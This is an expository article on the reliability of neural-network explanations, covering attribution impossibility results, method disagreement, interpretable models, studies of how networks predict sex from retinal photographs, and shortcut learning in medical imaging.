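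Randomisation is more useful as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper gives a similar demonstration using a copy of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. A simple classifier could still use the copy's internal values to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. The copy had learned nothing about films, but its internal values retained some information about the words in the sentence. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised copy as well, and counting only what the trained network adds as a finding.

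### A theorem about attributions

Even if a method passes all these tests, its scores may not let us predict what the network would do if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a large group of methods can't support such predictions, at least without knowing more about the network.

The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the (average) output for the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature gets the score it would get alone whenever the function is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people usually consider strengths.

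A single feature is enough to show the problem. Take

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²,

with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces any such method to give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But f has a slope of 1 at the input, while the slope of g is 3 − 4x, which is −1. If we increase the feature a little, one output rises and the other falls. A score of zero is no safer. The function h(x) = |2x − 1| is 1 at both ends, so its feature scores 0, yet its slope at the input is 2.

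The general proof works in the same way. We choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then bend the function between the input and the baseline until the total difference equals that score. When there are many features, we let the function ignore all but one, and linearity reduces the problem to that feature. The proof needs a class of models rich enough to contain these bent functions. ReLU networks easily qualify, because a few straight pieces are enough. The proof also needs a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.

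Seeing only the scores limits how well anyone can tell whether a model's output rises or falls. The models f and g both have a score of 1, but f's output rises and g's falls. If someone who sees that score answers "rises" with probability p, they are right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if the person tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the scores can guarantee better than this across all the models in the class, whichever two behaviours it is meant to tell apart.

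Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the theorem's worst case, which matters because nobody trains a network to deceive integrated gradients, and real networks may be better behaved than the theorem allows. Even for very simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a random a and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three of them images. They then tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods such as the gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better on the images.

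The image result is less damaging than it sounds. The team treated every pixel as a separate feature, and people who read heat maps seldom ask what would happen if one pixel changed. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, because people do read those scores one feature at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The function h shows why values near zero don't justify that conclusion.

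The theorem doesn't apply to the knot attribution, because gradients are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, the gradient can fail as it did on the toy function min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where two features that matter together each score zero.

### Asking the network directly

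Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then testing it on the network. For example, we can test whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis by changing the watermark's pixels many times and checking whether the output changes.

They work out how many attempts this takes. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, that we allow the feature to vary by up to δ, and that we count a change in the output of at least ε as a real effect. After n random tries, the chance of catching a real effect is at least

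1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance. The number rises steeply when features may act in combination. For 10 pixels and the same settings, the team needs roughly 20,000 runs of the network to pass 90%, which is still practical for many networks. For every pixel in a photograph it would be hopeless.

This remedy can only test causes that we already suspect. Someone has to suspect the watermark before testing for its effect, and a saliency map may raise that suspicion even if it is unreliable as evidence.

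### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used feature attributions in their daily work. Almost all the time, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were concerned when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against, and thought the prediction deserved trust only if the first was right.

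Both could have been right. For the function g above, integrated gradients gives the feature +1 and the gradient gives it −1. Both scores are correct because the first measures the feature's effect over the whole path from the baseline to the input, while the second measures the effect of a small change at the input. Such a disagreement is a sign that someone hasn't decided which effect they want to measure.

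Practitioners seem to have no good way to settle such conflicts. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the network so that the explanation methods agree. This spares users conflicting explanations, but it produces a different network and doesn't explain an answer the old one has already given. Methods can also agree without being faithful to the network. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about f and g, for example, but neither score shows which of the two is falling.

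### Explanations that move while the answer stays put

An attribution can also change when the output doesn't. The function g equals 1 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1, but its slope is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers to adjust, which leaves a lot of room to change the slopes without changing the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2019 in which researchers changed the attribution map almost at will while keeping the output fixed.

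The owner of a model can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. Methods such as LIME and SHAP learn about a model only by sending it inputs and recording the outputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how a company with a biased model could have a harmless stand-in answer the explainer's queries. The explanation would then accurately describe the stand-in instead of the model that makes the decisions. The paper concludes that auditors should not treat a clean result as proof of fairness unless they have access to the weights or the model's design makes its reasons visible.

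Ordinary choices in preparing data have milder effects. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after sorting numerical features into a few bins. With three equal-width bins, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of its total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, and many explanations changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did from running LIME twice. The top of the ranking never changed, so the first three features are a more reliable guide than those further down.

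### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, are almost copies of each other, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. Once the features are put on the same scale, three models that output x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 make almost the same predictions. Measured from a baseline of zero, attribution assigns all of the first model's output to x₁, all of the second's to x₂, and splits the third's about equally between them. Each attribution is faithful to its model, but none of them shows that one feature matters more than the other in the world.

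Different models can make the same predictions in different ways. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. It is common in practice because real measurements carry overlapping information. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models whose predictions agreed, using SHAP for all of them so that the explanation method could not cause any differences. The attributions still differed, which the paper traces to the family of model chosen for training. Earlier work it cites found that SHAP and integrated gradients attributions can change noticeably when the same design is retrained from a different random start.

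*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that when features overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up. The models of height illustrate the four-line proof. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it can be faithful only by leaving the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete. The preprint recommends averaging the attributions of many models and accepting that overlapping features will tie.

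Whether averaging is right depends on the question. Davies and colleagues wanted to learn about knots, so anything peculiar to one of their retrained networks was noise. If we want to know why a particular network gave a particular answer, its peculiarities may be the explanation, and averaging would remove them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, point out that researchers make this choice whenever they compare networks with different random starts, often without noticing.

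The effect also weakens experts' common inference that an answer is better supported when an attribution picks out a feature they find sensible. An equally accurate network might have relied on something else, and nobody would have seen its attribution map.

### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps only if people can use it, and surprisingly few experiments have tested whether they can. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested feature visualisation, in which a computer generates an image that makes one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. The image is meant to show people what the unit detects. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a patch covering a different place, and had to say which patch changed the unit's response more. Someone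 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What participants saw beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No visualisation | 60% |
| Generated images | 68% |
| Simpler aids, such as photographs that strongly activate the unit | 66–67% |

The generated images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs from a dataset. Each figure is uncertain by 3 or 4 percentage points, so the gap between 66% and 68% is too small to indicate a real difference.

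A more worrying problem is that people can explain away signs that something is wrong. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about tools of this kind. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. When a plot contained something strange that should have made them suspect the data or the model, some invented a story to make sense of it. An explanation can therefore seem plausible without being faithful, because the reader supplies most of the reasoning. Professional experience offers little protection, since an expert can think of more stories.

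### Models built to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining a network after the fact is a mistake when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network in every case, it would be a simpler version of the same model, and we wouldn't need the network. Because it doesn't always match, we can't be sure it is right about a given case. She recommends models whose calculations people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few scores.

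Rudin says that for tables of meaningful measurements, an interpretable model is usually no less accurate than a more complex one, though many people assume otherwise. For example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She also argues that when many different models are equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon effect, one of them is probably simple.

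Images and text are harder, because a single pixel or letter means nothing on its own. For images, researchers have built prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network may classify a bird as a cardinal because its crest and beak resemble a crest and a beak in the training pictures. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the prototypes often collapse, so that several which should represent different parts of the bird all represent the same patch. Even a network designed to give reasons can therefore give the same reason several times. The researchers prevent the collapse by forcing each class's prototypes to point in directions perpendicular to one another, and claim accuracy as good as any published on their benchmarks.

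For language, the most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights built by the company Guide Labs and described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the randomisation tests. The team labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with about 33,000 concepts, and added a layer near the end of the network that represents these concepts. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder, so engineers don't have to estimate those contributions afterwards. They can also turn a concept up or down and see the text change.

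Guide Labs reports that the penalty for interpretability is small. The extra layer takes up 4% of the weights, and in experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty stayed fixed as the models grew. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It's unclear from that comparison how much of the gap is due to interpretability and how much to less training, and Guide Labs has an obvious interest in the result. If independent teams confirm that the penalty is small, Rudin's claim will be much stronger in the area where it looked weakest.

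However, the exact sum covers only the last step. It shows that a concept contributed to a word, but an ordinary network in the layers below computed that the concept was present. The remainder has no labels. We can explain those layers and the remainder only after the fact.

Interpretable models don't always help their users. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

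Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept Rudin's point that every such explanation is incomplete. A road map is incomplete too, and we judge it by whether it gets us to the right place. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, though critical, takes roughly this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should predict what happens when we intervene on the network. The explanation should also come with error bars and a comparison against a copy of the network with random weights. An explanation that meets this standard for a stated purpose is worth having, even if it would fail for another.

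One argument for explaining a network after the fact applies especially to surprising answers. Replacing the network with an interpretable model won't reveal how the network reached its answer, and may not reproduce that answer. The knot project supports both sides. A linear model with the natural slope as its only input was as accurate as the network, as Rudin would predict for a table of meaningful measurements. But nobody had thought of the natural slope until an after-the-fact attribution narrowed the list of measurements to three.

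## How did researchers work out what networks see in retinal photographs?

The knot researchers could rank a short list of named measurements. Retinal photographs come with no such list, so researchers first have to think of features the network might have used.

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eye doctors photograph it through the pupil. In the picture, called a fundus photograph, the optic disc is a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Arteries and veins branch out from it across an orange-red background. The macula, which we use for detailed vision, is a darker area to one side of the disc, with the fovea at its centre. The choroid, a layer behind the retina, has larger blood vessels that show through in some eyes.

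Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs. It predicted patients' age, blood pressure and smoking, as well as their sex, which eye doctors could not tell from the photographs. Its AUC for sex was 0.97, meaning that, given one random man's photograph and one random woman's, it had a 97% chance of scoring the man's as more likely to be male. Guessing would give 50%. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, reports that the network's heat maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%.

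In 2021 a group of clinicians used Google software that designs and trains a network automatically. They trained the network on photographs from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and got an AUC of 0.93. It correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from that study, but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea was healthy and 69.4% when it wasn't, which the clinicians took as a sign that the network relied on the fovea. It may have, but UK Biobank's volunteers are mostly healthy, so a diseased eye would differ from the training photographs in other ways too. More surprisingly, the network was right 77.0% of the time on photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so at least part of what it used must still be present in a bad picture.

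### Measurements that people can make

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tried to predict sex from features that eye doctors already knew how to measure. They studied the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women in Japan, who were 26 years old on average and mostly short-sighted. They measured the angles and curves of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at eight spots around it. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. They tested it on each person in turn after fitting it to the others, and its AUC was 0.779. They reported this as an accuracy of 77.9%, but an AUC isn't the share of people classified correctly.

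The formula is published, so we can work out what it relied on. If we multiply each weight by the average difference between the men and the women, colour makes up more than four-fifths of the total. The men's photographs were redder, with red making up 52% of the total colour intensity on the side of the disc nearest the macula, compared with 49% for women. Yamashita and colleagues think this is because men have a thinner choroid, so its large vessels are easier to see.

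Some of the differences could easily have been due to chance, since there were about 40 measurements and only 112 people, all young and short-sighted. Delavari and colleagues raise this objection and note that the team didn't correct for the number of comparisons. But the same approach later gave an AUC of 0.804 for 1,653 adults with an average age of about 53, so the general result seems sound.

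The study by Yamashita and colleagues justifies the claim that a fundus photograph contains information about sex. It doesn't explain Poplin's network, and Yamashita and colleagues say they weren't trying to trace how the AI reached its answer. Their measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78, well below the network's 0.97. Two other types of model did no better with the same measurements, which suggests that the missing accuracy depends on features they didn't measure, although 112 eyes may be too few for a more complicated model to show an advantage.

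### Evidence patch by patch

Another approach was to build a network whose heat map is part of its calculation, so the map doesn't have to be estimated afterwards and can't be wrong about where the evidence came from. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues, in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), used a network that scores small patches of an image separately and averages the scores. The patch scores make up the heat map.

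The BagNet did about as well as Inception v3, an ordinary network that can combine information from the whole picture. So a network can reach that accuracy without measuring anything that stretches across the eye, such as the angle between two distant arteries, though an ordinary network might still use such measurements. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc and most of the evidence for "female" from the macula, but the researchers couldn't say which properties of those areas affected the prediction.

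### From heat maps to hypotheses

Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia used pictures of the network's behaviour to come up with ideas, which they then tested on new photographs. They worked in four phases.

In the first, they trained a convolutional network called VGG16 to predict sex, using 4,746 photographs for training and testing. They left out eyes with any disease so that the network couldn't rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The AUC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from a Vancouver hospital. These results are modest, probably because they had so few photographs; Poplin's team had several hundred times as many. A copy of the network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

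In the second phase, the team looked at heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and to some extent the fovea. They also used feature visualisation to alter photographs to maximise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the "female" versions faded. The team used these pictures to write 14 hypotheses that they could test by measurement, for example that the area around the disc is darker in men.

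In the third phase, the researchers measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs, half from men and half from women. They report that nine differed significantly between the sexes in the predicted direction. Their table shows ten below the usual 5% threshold, but the tenth, how much of the macula the vessels cover, doesn't appear among the later tests.

In the fourth phase, they retested nine properties on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five remained statistically significant. The effect sizes below are the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the typical spread within each sex.

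| Hypothesis | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's vessels have more branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men's vessels have more branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| The area around the disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Men's vessels have a greater total length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
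| Men have a larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the lower quarter on the temple side in men | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessels cover more of the whole photograph in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank, and the largest fell by about three-quarters. We should expect this when researchers keep only the properties that did well in a small sample, since some did well by luck. If the team had stopped after 100 photographs, they would have reported several differences that don't exist and exaggerated the rest.

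Even the five confirmed results are less secure than they look. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because each hypothesis was directional, but only the first three rows would pass two-sided tests. The 400 photographs also came from 297 patients, so the tests counted some people twice.

The heat maps that led to the hypotheses were weak evidence about the network. They came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the two methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. An edge detector would also highlight the vessels and the rim of the optic disc, since these are the sharpest edges in a fundus photograph. The team had a network trained on shuffled labels and could have compared its heat maps with the real network's, but they used it only as a benchmark for accuracy.

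Their preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), also describes a better network, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.79. They made the pictures with VGG16 instead because its simpler design gave pictures that were easier to understand. They also chose the feature visualisation settings by how understandable the pictures were. Choosing this way favours plausible pictures, whether or not they are faithful to what the network detects.

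Doubts about the heat maps don't weaken the evidence for the five differences. Delavari and colleagues say they used the pictures only for inspiration, and a hypothesis that passes a test on new photographs is no weaker for having come from a doubtful heat map. But these tests only show how eyes differ, so we still don't know whether the network used the differences they confirmed. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) quotes the team as saying that the research "opens the black box of AI", which goes further than the paper's evidence.

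### Teaching people the features

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs. In each trial, they saw a man's photograph beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. They did 100 trials without being told the answers, trained for about 15 minutes, and then did another 100. The training was a short presentation on the differences, followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each.

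| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and gained about 14 percentage points. The paper gives an effect size of 2.6 for the ophthalmologists, far larger than the effects in the eyes themselves. This figure compares the average gain with the spread of scores between people. Its size shows that the improvement was consistent, but people still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

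The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study in which novices learned to tell the sex of day-old chicks as well as professionals could, once somebody told them what to look for. Finding the feature may be the hard part, and a network could help with that.

Picking the man's photograph from a pair is the task that AUC describes, so we can compare the people's 66% directly with the network's 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues say the similar scores are consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network. That reading is generous, because two students can both score 66% on an exam while getting different questions right. To find out whether the people and the network relied on the same things, researchers would have to check whether both made mistakes on the same pairs.

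It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the presentation. Anyone who sees 50 pairs with the answers may pick up something the presentation didn't cover, such as the redness that Yamashita and colleagues measured. A third group that practised without the presentation would have helped separate the effect of the presentation from that of practice.

### Changing the photograph

Other researchers made counterfactual images, altering photographs to change the network's output. *Visually Explaining Decisions of Deep Neural Network Classifiers in Ophthalmology*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, studies counterfactuals alongside BagNets and points out that both resemble ways people explain their decisions. People might point to part of a picture or describe how it would have to look for them to change their minds.

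Delavari and colleagues' feature visualisations were a crude version of this, because they changed everything at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) found a way to change one thing at a time. The team, mostly from Google, first trained a classifier that predicted sex from UK Biobank photographs with an AUC of 0.94.

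Next they trained an image generator called StylEx. Its encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and its generator turns the list back into a photograph. Training rewards the pair for making a realistic image that resembles the original, and penalises them if the classifier responds differently to the copy. Without this penalty, the generator might leave out a faint detail that the classifier relies on but people wouldn't notice was missing.

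The generator has many internal controls that each change some aspect of the image. The researchers turned each control up and down by a fixed amount, ran the altered photographs through the classifier and recorded how much its output changed. They kept the controls that most often changed the output by more than 0.15. They discarded any that pushed the output in opposite directions, because these tended to produce unrealistic images.

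Finally, they showed the original and altered images to a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinicians, including one ophthalmologist for the eye photographs. The clinicians described what had changed, and the whole panel discussed why it might affect the prediction. They included social scientists because a network's predictions can reflect how people live and how hospitals work, as well as people's bodies.

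The panel examined eight prediction tasks. In fundus photographs, the images showed widened veins when the classifier predicted smoking and narrowed arteries when it predicted high blood pressure. Doctors already knew about both effects, so the method can find real ones. In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. The panel attributed this to anaemia being common in women of reproductive age. A heat map would probably have highlighted the eyelid, and an ophthalmologist could easily have invented a medical reason for that.

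### The choroid

Making the vessels of the choroid more visible in an image raised the predicted chance that the patient was male. Lang and colleagues say this is the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. Their panel suspected a cause peculiar to the dataset, such as differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation between the men and women in it.

The conflict may be smaller than they thought, because the four studies they cite are about how thick the choroid is, not how visible its vessels are. Yamashita and colleagues had already reported that the choroidal vessels were easier to see in men, in a study of young Japanese volunteers. UK Biobank's volunteers are mostly white and middle-aged, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

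They could share an indirect cause, though. The men in the Japanese study had longer eyes than the women, by almost a millimetre on average, and Lang and colleagues' panel named eye length as a possible explanation. The network might then be responding to a sign of eye length, which differs between the sexes but also varies a great deal within each sex.

The counterfactual images are better evidence about the network than Delavari and colleagues' measurements, because the researchers changed the photograph and saw the output change. But "more visible choroidal vessels" is the panel's description of how the photograph changed. A control may alter thousands of pixels, and the classifier may respond to a fainter change than the striking one people notice. Lang and colleagues admit that experts sometimes couldn't describe a change at all, and that turning a control too far can make the generator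 produce unrealistic images.

### How much do these features explain?

We can estimate how much of the networks' accuracy the confirmed features could account for. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in men and women, an effect size of d gives an AUC of

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the strongest confirmed feature, the number of branching points, d is 0.30 and the AUC is 0.58. If all five confirmed features were independent of one another, we could combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squared effects. That gives 0.55, or an AUC of 0.65. The true figure is probably lower, because branching points and branches are nearly the same thing counted twice.

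| What predicts sex | AUC |
|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 |
| Lang and colleagues' network | 0.94 |
| Yamashita and colleagues' measurements | 0.78 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| People after training | 0.66 |
| Delavari and colleagues' five features combined (estimate) | at most about 0.65 |
| The strongest of the five alone (estimate) | 0.58 |

These figures come from different photographs, so small gaps between them mean little. But the highest AUC, 0.97, corresponds to an effect size of about 2.7, roughly five times the estimate for the five features together. Those features might account for most of what Delavari and colleagues' own network could do, but the best networks must be using much more.

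Even a feature that predicted sex perfectly might not be the one a network uses. Men and women differ in average shoe size, but that doesn't explain how a network tells them apart in photographs of faces. In the retinal photographs, vessels did not cover more of the whole image in men, although the thick vessels produced by feature visualisation had suggested they would. The remaining difference was mainly in branching, and nobody had checked whether adding branches to a photograph changes the network's output.

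Colour is perhaps the most promising lead. It contributed most to Yamashita and colleagues' formula, and it is consistent with the choroidal vessels in Lang and colleagues' images. It could also still be detectable in photographs too poor for a specialist to assess. Delavari and colleagues would have missed most of it because they converted the photographs to grey before measuring brightness. The darker ring they found around men's optic discs may even be the same effect, since green contributes most of the brightness in a grey conversion and Yamashita and colleagues found less green there in men.

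Researchers could test how much an existing network relies on colour by removing the differences in colour from photographs and measuring how far its AUC falls. This would work only if the altered photographs weren't so strange that the AUC fell for other reasons. Training a new network on the same altered photographs would instead show how much information about sex the eye contains apart from colour. If the existing network did badly and the new one did well, colour would partly explain the existing network's answers, but there would still be plenty of other differences between men's and women's eyes to find.

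## How can anyone tell whether a correct answer rests on a real signal?

A network that uses the colour of a retinal photograph to tell men from women might be responding to the eye or to how the photograph was taken. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection can't show which, because a shortcut based on how they were taken works as well there as a real sign in the eye.

An invented example shows how well a network can perform by using a shortcut. Hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia, and Hospital B supplies another 1,000, of which only 20 show pneumonia. The network has learned only to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, perhaps by the lettering in the corner. It therefore gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one.

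To calculate the AUC, we pair each of the 420 pneumonia cases with each of the 1,580 other images and count how often the pneumonia case scores higher. A tie counts as half.

| Pneumonia case from | Other image from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 392,000 | Right |
| A | A | 240,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 12,000 | Wrong |

The AUC is (392,000 + 259,600/2) / 663,600, or about 0.79. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and a doctor at hospital A would learn nothing from the network. New images from the same two hospitals would again give an AUC of about 0.79.

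### Shortcuts that researchers have caught

A "Clever Hans" is a network whose correct answers rest on a spurious signal. The name comes from a horse that became famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. Hans in fact relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see a human face.

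In the best-known machine version, a classifier recognised horses in photographs by a copyright watermark and failed when researchers removed it (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a collection of Flickr pictures used in an image-recognition competition. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a watermark in the lower left corner. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the competition's organisers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for many years.

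*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adapted the experiment to a different kind of network. Its heat maps also highlighted the watermarks, along with the bars that horses jump over and the surrounding fences. Watermarks have nothing to do with horses, but fences often appear with horses outside the collection too, so whether a fence is a shortcut depends on where people intend to use the classifier.

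Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, encountered the two-hospital problem in real data. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

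Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to explain the gap. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, in which the network ranks the pneumonia image higher. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of these pairs match a Mount Sinai pneumonia image with an NIH image without pneumonia. If the network ranked all of those correctly by recognising the hospital, and scored 0.805 on pairs within Mount Sinai and 0.733 on pairs within the NIH, its overall AUC would be about 0.93 even if it got every other pair wrong.

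To test this explanation, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the team varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
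| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network did on new images from the same hospitals. It did no better on images from Indiana. It may have done worse there, but that is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays did much worse on images from new hospitals. Developers had often taken the positive and negative images from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections, such as text markers or patient positioning, also predicted the disease.

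Hill and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained networks on an absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks did better than chance, though nobody thinks a knee joint shows signs of either habit. They were probably detecting things that go with diet, such as a patient's sex or the clinic that took the X-ray. A network that predicts something more plausible from the same images could be relying on similar cues, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the knee itself contains a sign of what it predicts.

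### When the pattern is real but the answer misleads

Some misleading patterns have causes other than how people assembled the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death.

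In the data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than made up for their extra risk. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

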